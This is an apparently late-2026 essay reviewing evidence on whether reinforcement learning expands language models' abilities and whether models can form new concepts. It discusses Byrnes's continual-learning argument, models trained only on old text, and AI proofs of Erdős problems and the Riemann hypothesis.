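Human text contains many worked solutions to mathematics problems but far fewer step-by-step records of someone using a search tool, so we might expect reinforcement learning to improve tool use more than mathematics. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model must find the director's name before searching for the nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77, a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained to imitate expert searches solved 73.

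The gain over the original model is too small to be convincing. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the original didn't and failed one that the original solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger. The reinforcement learning model and the imitator trained on the same 200 questions, but the former solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't, while the imitator solved only one that it couldn't. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

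A larger study, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It compared 14 pretrained models with their finished versions on three tests of tool use. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the finished version gained less than the pretrained one from having up to 128 attempts. On a simulated shopping site, Google's pretrained Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the finished version. But the finished version solved 26% of the tasks every time, and the pretrained model solved none that consistently. The finished models had also gone through instruction tuning and other training, and the researchers tested them with extended reasoning switched off, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the difference.

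Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion weights through reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its internal signals of mistakes in the working stayed about the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning appeared only during reinforcement learning. Both results could be right, because Bangera and Gupta looked at one kind of signal in one small model.

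*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) still described conflicting findings about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. On balance, the evidence suggests that standard training on small models mostly makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, and that it can build new methods when the model already has the necessary steps and sometimes succeeds. It is much less certain whether the leading models have gained many new methods. The largest models in the comparisons above have about 35 billion weights, and companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their best models, so outsiders usually can't repeat the tests on them.

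### Fields without an answer key

A program can check whether software passes its tests, but it can't reliably check whether a history essay is fair or a research question deserves five years of work. In such fields, developers have to rely on human judgement or on a reward model that copies it, so Demski's lower ceiling applies again. Practice in checkable fields could still help if what the model learns carries over.

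In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same 4-billion-weight model in several ways, each with 5,000 prompts.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
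| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's programming, although the training problems included almost no programming. It also improved the model's conversation, but much less than training directly on conversation did. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored only about as well at conversation as the model trained on mathematics.

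In the last row, training on conversation improved mathematics and programming about as much as mathematics practice did, though the reward model never received the correct answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognize some correct reasoning. Both kinds of training may instead have mostly brought out abilities from pretraining, in which case the improvement in programming isn't a transfer of something learned in mathematics. The runs also lasted only a few hours, and a language model judged the conversations, so its preferences affected the scores.

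Other results suggest that transfer is limited. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites evidence that reasoning learned from checkable problems helps much less with general question answering, although it also describes experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than imitation did. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after it practiced searching.

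### Byrnes and his critics

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most of what language models can do still comes from imitation, even after reinforcement learning. When a reader asked why he wrote about the models as though they had only ever learned by imitation, Byrnes admitted that he had mixed together several claims. He said he wasn't strongly committed to the claim that most of their ability comes from imitation and hadn't defined "most". He also said his main argument, about whether a model can learn by imitation how to keep learning, doesn't depend on that claim. Part of his evidence is the study by Yue and colleagues and others like it, which he acknowledges don't cover the latest models.

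A reader of his post *llms are still mostly powered by imitative learning not rl* highlighted two of its arguments. First, a model can learn something from every token it imitates, while reinforcement learning needs vastly more tokens to teach it anything new. For example, a 10,000-token attempt may receive only a grade of right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. Second, imitation gives the model its methods of reasoning, and reinforcement learning may mainly improve how well it chooses when to use each one.

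Reinforcement learning is slow because each outcome carries little information, but that doesn't mean its results must be modest. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by combining its own search with the outcomes of 4.9 million games, which amount to at most 0.6 megabytes. Most tasks for language models lack exact rules like Go's, so the models may not learn as much from each outcome.

Another reader objected that the models program much better than one would expect from imitating their training text. On the Alignment Forum, a commenter named Levoso answered a similar claim about pretraining by arguing that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so we may soon learn little about current models from earlier papers. This is a good reason to be less sure of Byrnes's view, but reinforcement learning could take up more of the training without accounting for more of the models'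 ability.

An AI company could provide much better evidence by testing one of its leading models before and after reinforcement learning, with thousands of attempts at new problems whose answers are hard to guess. If the finished model regularly solved problems that the pretrained model never did, the company could check whether the methods it used appear in the training data.

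## Whether models can form concepts absent from their training data

A new method can consist entirely of familiar concepts, as when small networks found shortcuts by combining steps they had already learned. But a new concept, such as the gene or the matrix, lets people ask questions they previously had no way to state. Benson-Tilsen doubts that models can work out such concepts for themselves. Steven Byrnes argues that a language model can't keep building new concepts on top of one another while its weights stay fixed, and that it can't learn to do so by imitating people.

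### Learning that changes the learner

Continual learning is the lasting acquisition of knowledge or skills from experience after the main training ends. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model starts every conversation with the same weights and can draw on earlier conversations only through stored notes.

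Many people treat this as a problem of losing information, which longer prompts and better notes could solve. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the case for that approach with an analogy to flight. Engineers built airplanes without flapping wings, so perhaps developers can build a useful AI system without changing its weights, provided it can hold enough text and find the right notes.

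In March 2026, Byrnes argued that this overlooks most of what learning does. His examples of real continual learning include AlphaZero and a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Each has a procedure for choosing the next move and a rule for permanently changing its weights afterwards. These programs start from scratch and become experts without anyone to copy, and each thing they learn helps them learn the next. He thinks people learn in a similar way, and that no set of notes could replace the twenty years it takes a fifteen-year-old to become a leading expert.

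Byrnes imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a simulated world for 100 years and opening it to find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doesn't believe that language models with fixed weights could produce anything comparable, no matter how much text their prompts could hold. He allows that future models might match what the geniuses do in one minute, since people can't build many new concepts in a minute either.

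### Why copying a learner may not be enough

Byrnes doubts that a language model, by learning to predict people, also acquires their ability to keep learning. Suppose, for example, that a network like a language model is trained to imitate the Atari program as it improves over a million moves, from random play to skilled play. Developers then freeze the network's weights and have it play another ten million moves. The Atari program would keep improving over that many moves, but Byrnes predicts that the imitator would not play much better than the best play it was trained on.

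An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a player that keeps learning. It could search every possible program, work out that the player is a network with a certain rule for changing its weights, and run that network itself. A real imitator can only become a fixed network, so to keep up it would have to represent millions of changes to another network's weights in its own activations. Byrnes accepts that networks can imitate a few such changes this way. But he thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of them lead to is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm instead of imitating one.

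Some researchers report training networks to learn by showing them records of other programs learning. Byrnes replies that these networks may have picked up only the teacher program's final strategy. Someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game opponent, and then beats it in two, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. He suggests ending the records before the teacher reaches its best play, to see whether the student network keeps improving on its own.

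A reader tried something like this on a tiny scale. A small network learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It trained on runs of only 50 steps but kept learning usefully up to step 100. This counts against the claim in its most general form. But the task is far simpler than learning a new science. The method needs only each machine's average payout and number of tries, and the network was of a type that updates an internal memory at every step.

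### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes's best-known example is about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose developers removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the finished model's prompt. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further, though nobody has run the experiment.

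He expects the model to fail because the concepts depend on one another. For example, the rule that turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y) can be written compactly as a matrix. This rule turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points in the same direction and is three times as long, so (1, 1) is an "eigenvector" of the matrix. Someone who doesn't know what a matrix is can't follow the usual definition of an eigenvector, and later chapters define further concepts in terms of eigenvectors. A student spends weeks on this, and her brain changes as each concept becomes familiar, whereas the model's weights stay the same as it reads.

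A language model also has a limited number of steps in which to make sense of the page, because it processes each token through a fixed series of layers and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. Byrnes thinks a model can't make progress on eigenvectors until it has made sense of matrices, so it would run out of layers on a long chain of unfamiliar concepts.

A reader replied that written reasoning removes this limit. When a model writes a token, the result from its last layer can influence the first layer at the next token. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to a million steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write itself a clear explanation, and use that when it gets to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations that suit its early layers.

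Byrnes answers that such notes are only more text in the prompt, like another chapter of the textbook. The textbook already explains what a matrix is. If the model can't absorb that explanation while producing one token, it will be no better able to absorb it at the next, because its weights are the same. The student's notes help her because she changed while writing them. If she sent them back in time to herself before the course, she would still need weeks of study.

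This answer seems too strong. A model doesn't have to grasp eigenvectors all at once if it can replace each unfamiliar term with its definition until only familiar terms are left. It could check the example above using only arithmetic. But the text grows quickly. If every definition uses three other new terms, a concept six levels up expands into 3⁶ = 729 pieces, and the model may have to repeat the expansion each time the concept comes up. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle carry out any computation in its prompt without understanding it. The remaining dispute is whether good notes could save a model most of that work, as a learned concept does for a person.

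He supports his view by pointing to the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on pretraining data, and to reports that models struggle with private software full of unusual, interconnected parts. This evidence fits his view, but it would also fit a model that can learn new concepts from its prompt slowly and unreliably. The ARC-AGI-3 games show that models with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but each game has only a few rules, which a player can describe in ordinary words.

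Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid, or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also doesn't rule out a program that collects a model's experiences and repeatedly trains the model on them. If that worked, the continual learning would come from the training program, not from anything the model had learned by imitation.

Developers already train new models partly on earlier models' successful work, though this process is slow. One reader suggested that a series of models can learn from experience this way even if no single model does. Another pointed to a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to the model's weights. Byrnes doesn't think this amounts to continual learning in his sense. He also believes that a closed group of language models couldn't invent useful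 concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader challenged this belief, he declined to argue further and said that time would tell.

### Models trained only on old text

The closest existing experiments use models that were trained only on old text and so should lack every later concept. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

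A twin model with the same design and amount of computing, but trained on modern web text, did better on standard tests on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and simple numerical tasks.

Programming is a more demanding test, because there were no digital computers in 1930. Levine and colleagues put a few working Python functions in the prompt and asked for a new one. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. The old-text models slowly improved with more training computation, but all their correct programs were either simple one-line programs or small changes to a function in the prompt.

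In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". The model had to write the function that decodes it. It correctly copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, though people wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1930, so the model could have learned this in training. With 100 attempts, it could also have succeeded by luck. A model that made this change blindly in 2% of its attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

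Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and set it a much harder task. The aim was for the model to arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature* by the science writer Philip Ball. Hla described observations that physicists of the time could have made. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if the light's frequency is high enough. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets.

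The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But it didn't develop this, and most of its attempts failed. It used the language of physics plausibly without connecting the phenomena. The one good answer is hard to interpret, because someone who already knows the right theory can pick out a lucky phrase from many wrong ones, while a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer it.

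### Why the old-text models' failures are weak evidence

The models in these experiments are small and not very capable. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
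|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM. The questions, written for modern pupils, put the older models at some disadvantage. Even so, a model that can only guess at the harder questions was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics. Its failure to do so provides almost no evidence about whether a leading model of 2026 could form a new concept.

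There is also much less old text to train on. TypewriterLM had 54 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Olmo 3 used, and was trained on them about two and a half times over. The text is also of lower quality because it all comes from scanned paper. In a controlled comparison by Levine and colleagues, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI scanning systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

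These problems make the old-text models look worse than they would with better data, but leaks of modern information into their training make them look better. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and something about the United Nations and the division of Germany, all from after its cutoff. Such leaks can happen because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Training a model to hold conversations can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after that stage a smaller version produced the numbered lists typical of web articles. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM only on answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the".

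One way to check for leaks is to measure how well a model predicts descriptions of historical events. Luo and colleagues divide the model's total prediction penalty for a description by ln 2 to convert it to bits, then by the description's length in bytes. A higher score in bits per byte means a worse prediction. Across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, the old-text models' scores rose after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's stayed fairly level. The cutoffs are therefore real on the whole, but an average over thousands of events can't rule out one important leak. A single modern footnote about relativity would barely change the average, yet it could ruin a test of whether the model can discover relativity.

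*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

Larger models trained on old text would help most. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, however, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of this kind. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the planned model would still be far behind today's leading models.

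### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an especially ambitious version of these experiments at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He regards this as a test for AGI. 张 reports that the projects in Ball's feature leave AI well short of a breakthrough like Einstein's.

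Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models will fail such a test because of how they work. He distinguishes three kinds of inference: deduction derives consequences from accepted premises, induction finds general rules in many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein noticed that someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would be pressed to the floor just as on Earth, and proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and couldn't have deduced his starting assumptions because they were the premises. In his view, a language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from those assumptions but couldn't make the "jump" to them.

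One experiment appears to support this. 张 describes how the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. They hoped the model would find that law, but it arrived at a different law for each system, each with its own errors. It learned something from the orbits without finding what they had in common. However, the model was built for orbits and knew no physics or mathematics from text, so we can't tell from this result how a leading language model would do. Zahavy's case study is also better evidence of what Einstein had to do than of the limits of trained networks.

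A training cutoff of 1911 is also awkward for testing the jump, because Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907. In 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have all of this in its data. The remaining work was extremely hard, and took Einstein four more years and the help of a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann. A model that completed it would be a superb physicist, but it would have started from the assumption that Zahavy considers the bottleneck. If it failed, it would have done no worse than almost every physicist alive in 1911.

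An earlier cutoff avoids this problem only if the researchers don't reveal the idea to the model. Hla's model had seen nothing from after 1900, but Hla described the lift thought experiment in the prompt. Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, makes a similar complaint about BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Its developers gave it data that already fitted the laws, so it never had to separate the useful observations from the noise.

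Collins, a sociologist of science, also argues that scientists have to invent new language for problems nobody foresaw, and that they do this as a community. He concludes that AI can't make a genuine scientific discovery without being involved with practising scientists. That may be true of systems that only read what scientists publish, but it is less clear for a model that works with scientists every day, proposes terms to them and sees which ones they find useful.

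### Inferring what no document states

Demski's main example of a model learning a concept for itself comes from *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 study by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained language models further on separate examples that had something in common, but never stated what it was. In one experiment, each example gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed city with a code number. If the unnamed city is 344 kilometres from London, 878 from Berlin and 1,053 from Madrid, it must be Paris. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, such as what country it is in. It did this with no examples in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

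In the experiment that Demski cited, a model was trained on separate examples of an unnamed function, such as 2 giving 7 and 10 giving 15. The model could sometimes state that the function adds five, and could also work out the input from the output. The researchers found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

The model did more than repeat its training data, since no example contained the conclusion. Still, Benson-Tilsen's objection that the model only attached a label to elements it already had seems right about these experiments. The model already knew about Paris and addition, and had to identify which familiar thing fitted the evidence. A harder test would hide a pattern that can't be described briefly in terms the model already knows, then check whether the model uses that pattern to learn related ones faster.

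The study also bears on Byrnes's argument, because the models learned through changes to their weights. He doesn't deny that training can put new knowledge into a model. The result is a warning to anyone who wants to remove a concept from a training set. Treutlein and colleagues began by asking whether a model could piece together censored knowledge from scattered hints. If developers deleted every mention of matrices but left in thousands of worked solutions to pairs of equations, a model might reconstruct some of the deleted knowledge.

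### Tracing discoveries to the training data

Another approach is to ask what makes a training set good for discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) focus on "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the data. They rely on an old result in statistics. If 12 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 12% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, the share of monofacts in a training set indicates how much remains unseen.

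Kalai and Vempala had used this result in 2024 to explain why models make things up. A model whose probabilities match its data has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and most of those are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries must also come from the unseen statements. They add a "frontier" of candidates that the data make plausible without settling. If each candidate has a probability of being true between α and β, then for statements the model draws from the frontier,

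α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected falsehoods ≤ β / (1 − β).

If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model should produce one falsehood for each discovery, and if the chance is 10%, it should produce nine. A model that makes discoveries by guessing must also make mistakes, and it will make more of them per discovery when its guesses are less likely to be true.

The monofact rate, μ, limits how often discoveries can occur. Without the terms for calibration errors and sampling, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output is between α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ, where ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With hypothetical values of μ = 20%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 60%, between 0.8% and 10% of the output should be discoveries.

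Uzunoglu and colleagues then varied the share of monofacts in real training sets. Models proposed either chemical formulas for materials with given properties or changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer from a test set newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries, in two model families and with different amounts of reasoning. The diversity of the training sets didn't explain the effect, which weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models' probabilities less accurate.

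So the training data can affect what a model discovers, even when they don't contain the discovery. That fits the view that performance depends heavily on data, but it doesn't settle whether models can form new concepts, because the theory starts with a fixed list of possible statements, some of them unseen. A new chemical formula is on such a list because it combines known elements in a standard notation, whereas a new concept adds statements that nobody could have listed beforehand.

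### What a decisive experiment would need

A convincing test would compare two models close to the leading ones in size and training, one trained on data with a concept filtered out and the other on the full data. Linear algebra would be a poor concept to remove, because so much of physics, statistics and computing depends on it that the model would lose much of those fields too. Several smaller, more recent concepts that little else depends on would work better. Before the test, researchers would have to check whether traces of each concept remained in the filtered data, for example by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to sentences that use it.

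They could then give the model a textbook on the missing concept and let it reason and take notes without a time limit, with its weights fixed. Another copy would train on the same textbook. They would test both copies on new questions that the book doesn't answer, and give the same test to people with a similar background who had a few weeks to study. If the copy with fixed weights did about as well as the people, Byrnes's prediction would be wrong. If only the trained copy did well, he would be right about fixed weights, but developers would have good reason to expect that regular retraining could overcome the limit.

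Testing whether a model can invent a concept requires a different experiment. A third copy would get no textbook and no hint that a concept is missing, only a long series of problems that the concept would make easier. It might come up with something other than what people invented, so the judges shouldn't look for a match. They could give its notes to a fresh copy and see whether that copy solves new problems faster than one without them. A large improvement would show that the notes contained something useful that a model with the same weights could apply. This result would matter much more for Benson-Tilsen's view than another correct answer to a question people could already ask.

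A cheaper test requires no specially trained model. When mathematicians introduce a new concept after a model's cutoff date, researchers could put the founding papers in the prompt and write questions that go beyond them. They would have to run the test before the papers entered the next model's training data, and they might wait a long time for a concept as far from existing ones as matrices once were.

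## What the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show

The experiments with old text used small models, because nobody has trained a leading model without modern knowledge. Open problems in mathematics let researchers test the best models as they are, since no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

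A new answer doesn't always need a new method. A pupil who multiplies two 40-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before gets a new answer with an old method. Similarly, a model that solves an open problem can't have copied the solution, but it may have copied every technique it used.

Sometimes a problem listed as open has already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted a language model's proof of a supposedly open problem from Paul Erdős's list. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes this case and a similar result from a team led by Google DeepMind, which ran a model on 700 problems listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A forgotten solution is much less likely for the most famous problems,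 because so many specialists have looked.

A failure on an open problem can also be misleading. Barreto and his friend Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. The model may have learned from human writing that people usually fail at such problems.

### Two problems from Paul Erdős

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The set {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but adding 10 would change that, because 2 divides 10. Problem 1196 on the list is a question Erdős asked in 1966 about the possible size of such sets. In April 2026, Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the model found an approach that led to a correct proof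 less than a page long.

The proof's starting point surprised specialists. People who had worked on the problem began by translating it into probability theory. GPT kept the original terms, yet its solution implicitly connected the numbers to probability, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026). Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared GPT's approach to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

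Price can't have supplied the key idea, since he says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets. Barreto helped find mathematicians who could. The result also counts against the simplest version of the imitation view, in which a model reproduces the most common approach in its data, which here would have been probability. However, Price and Barreto had been giving chatbots batches of Erdős problems for months, and over many attempts a model will sometimes start in an unusual way.

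The unit distance problem is older and better known. If four points are the corners of a square with sides of length one, four pairs of points are exactly one unit apart. If we tilt the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles, there are five such pairs. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of these pairs among n points grows no faster than

n^(1 + C / log log n),

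where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with more pairs than this.

Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The model refuted it with algebraic number theory, an existing field that studies number systems built from the solutions of equations. Nobody had successfully applied the field to this problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Gowers acknowledges that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thinks no human deserves credit for the solution.

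Nine mathematicians commented on the proof and presented a streamlined version, and others substantially improved the bound within weeks. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version, for real numbers, of another Erdős conjecture, which says that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. For example, if a number can be paired with itself, adding pairs from 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 7 different sums, and multiplying them gives 9 different products. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, there are 10 sums and 7 products. So the model's approach was useful beyond the original problem, though people applied it to the new one.

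### From the zeros of the zeta function to the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function turns one complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, into another. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input that gives zero has a real part of ½. If so, the number of primes up to any point stays close to the value given by a known formula.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a related question. The company had told Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself, but Claude soon switched to working out what share of the zeros must have a real part of ½. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

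Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are in the right place would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many zeros could be in the wrong place and still make up 0% of the total. Similarly, there are infinitely many perfect squares, but they make up only 0.1% of the whole numbers up to a million, and their share falls toward zero as we count higher.

According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate copies of itself to check its approaches. The people involved did little more than encourage it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed "a new real idea", and the result seemed to provide one. But he saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis.

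Few people would keep going after 650 failures, so persistence must have helped. But a blind search among possible proofs would need vastly more than 650 attempts, so Claude must also have had a good sense of which ideas were worth trying, whether it learned that sense from human papers or developed it along the way. Claude also chose its own question, although the question was well known and had a record to beat.

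The pace increased in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of the seven Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706. The most notable was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

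On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general version. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the organizations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the checks also covered whether the code states the real hypothesis or an easier variant.

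Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he steered the work toward combining two ideas that appeared in a simplified setting, one of them already new, and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that are zero several times at the same point. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3, so its derivative is zero there too. But whole numbers have nothing quite like a derivative. Ideas from the simplified setting led to the idea of chaining together theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating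 one of the repeated zeros. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this proposal to astonish other mathematicians.

The result therefore combines two borrowed ideas, Stepanov's strategy and the theta lifts, in a new way. Alpöge's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's October results and ends less than six weeks later. Unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it, according to Quanta Magazine. The account comes from only one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. A full record of Alpöge's exchanges with Claude would be better evidence of how much each contributed.

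On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that was stronger than OpenAI's. Williams writes that it would have been huge news if the Riemann proof hadn't overshadowed it.

### First Proof

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often models succeed. Tao (2026) warns in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the human help or the computing involved. One exception is a second DeepMind team, which reported in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%.

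AI's success on Erdős problems may also partly reflect the choice of problems, since most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well. This doubt applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could say afterwards that AI had only solved a problem that happened to suit it.

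First Proof, the test with unpublished research problems, avoids most of these difficulties. The mathematicians who contribute the problems have solved them but have never posted the solutions. The organizers controlled the second round much more strictly than the first.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 | 10 new ones |
| Who ran the models | Anyone who wanted to | The organizers |
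| Human help | Possible | None |
| Grading | No official verification | 30 mathematicians |
| Outcome | Over half solved, some solutions still unverified in May | 7 solved by at least one of four systems, 6 by the best system |

A solution passed in June if it needed at most minor revisions. The best system, from ETH Zurich, had three companies' chatbots check and improve ChatGPT's answers. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, came second, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself came third, and a Princeton system came last. Tao puts the computing costs at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

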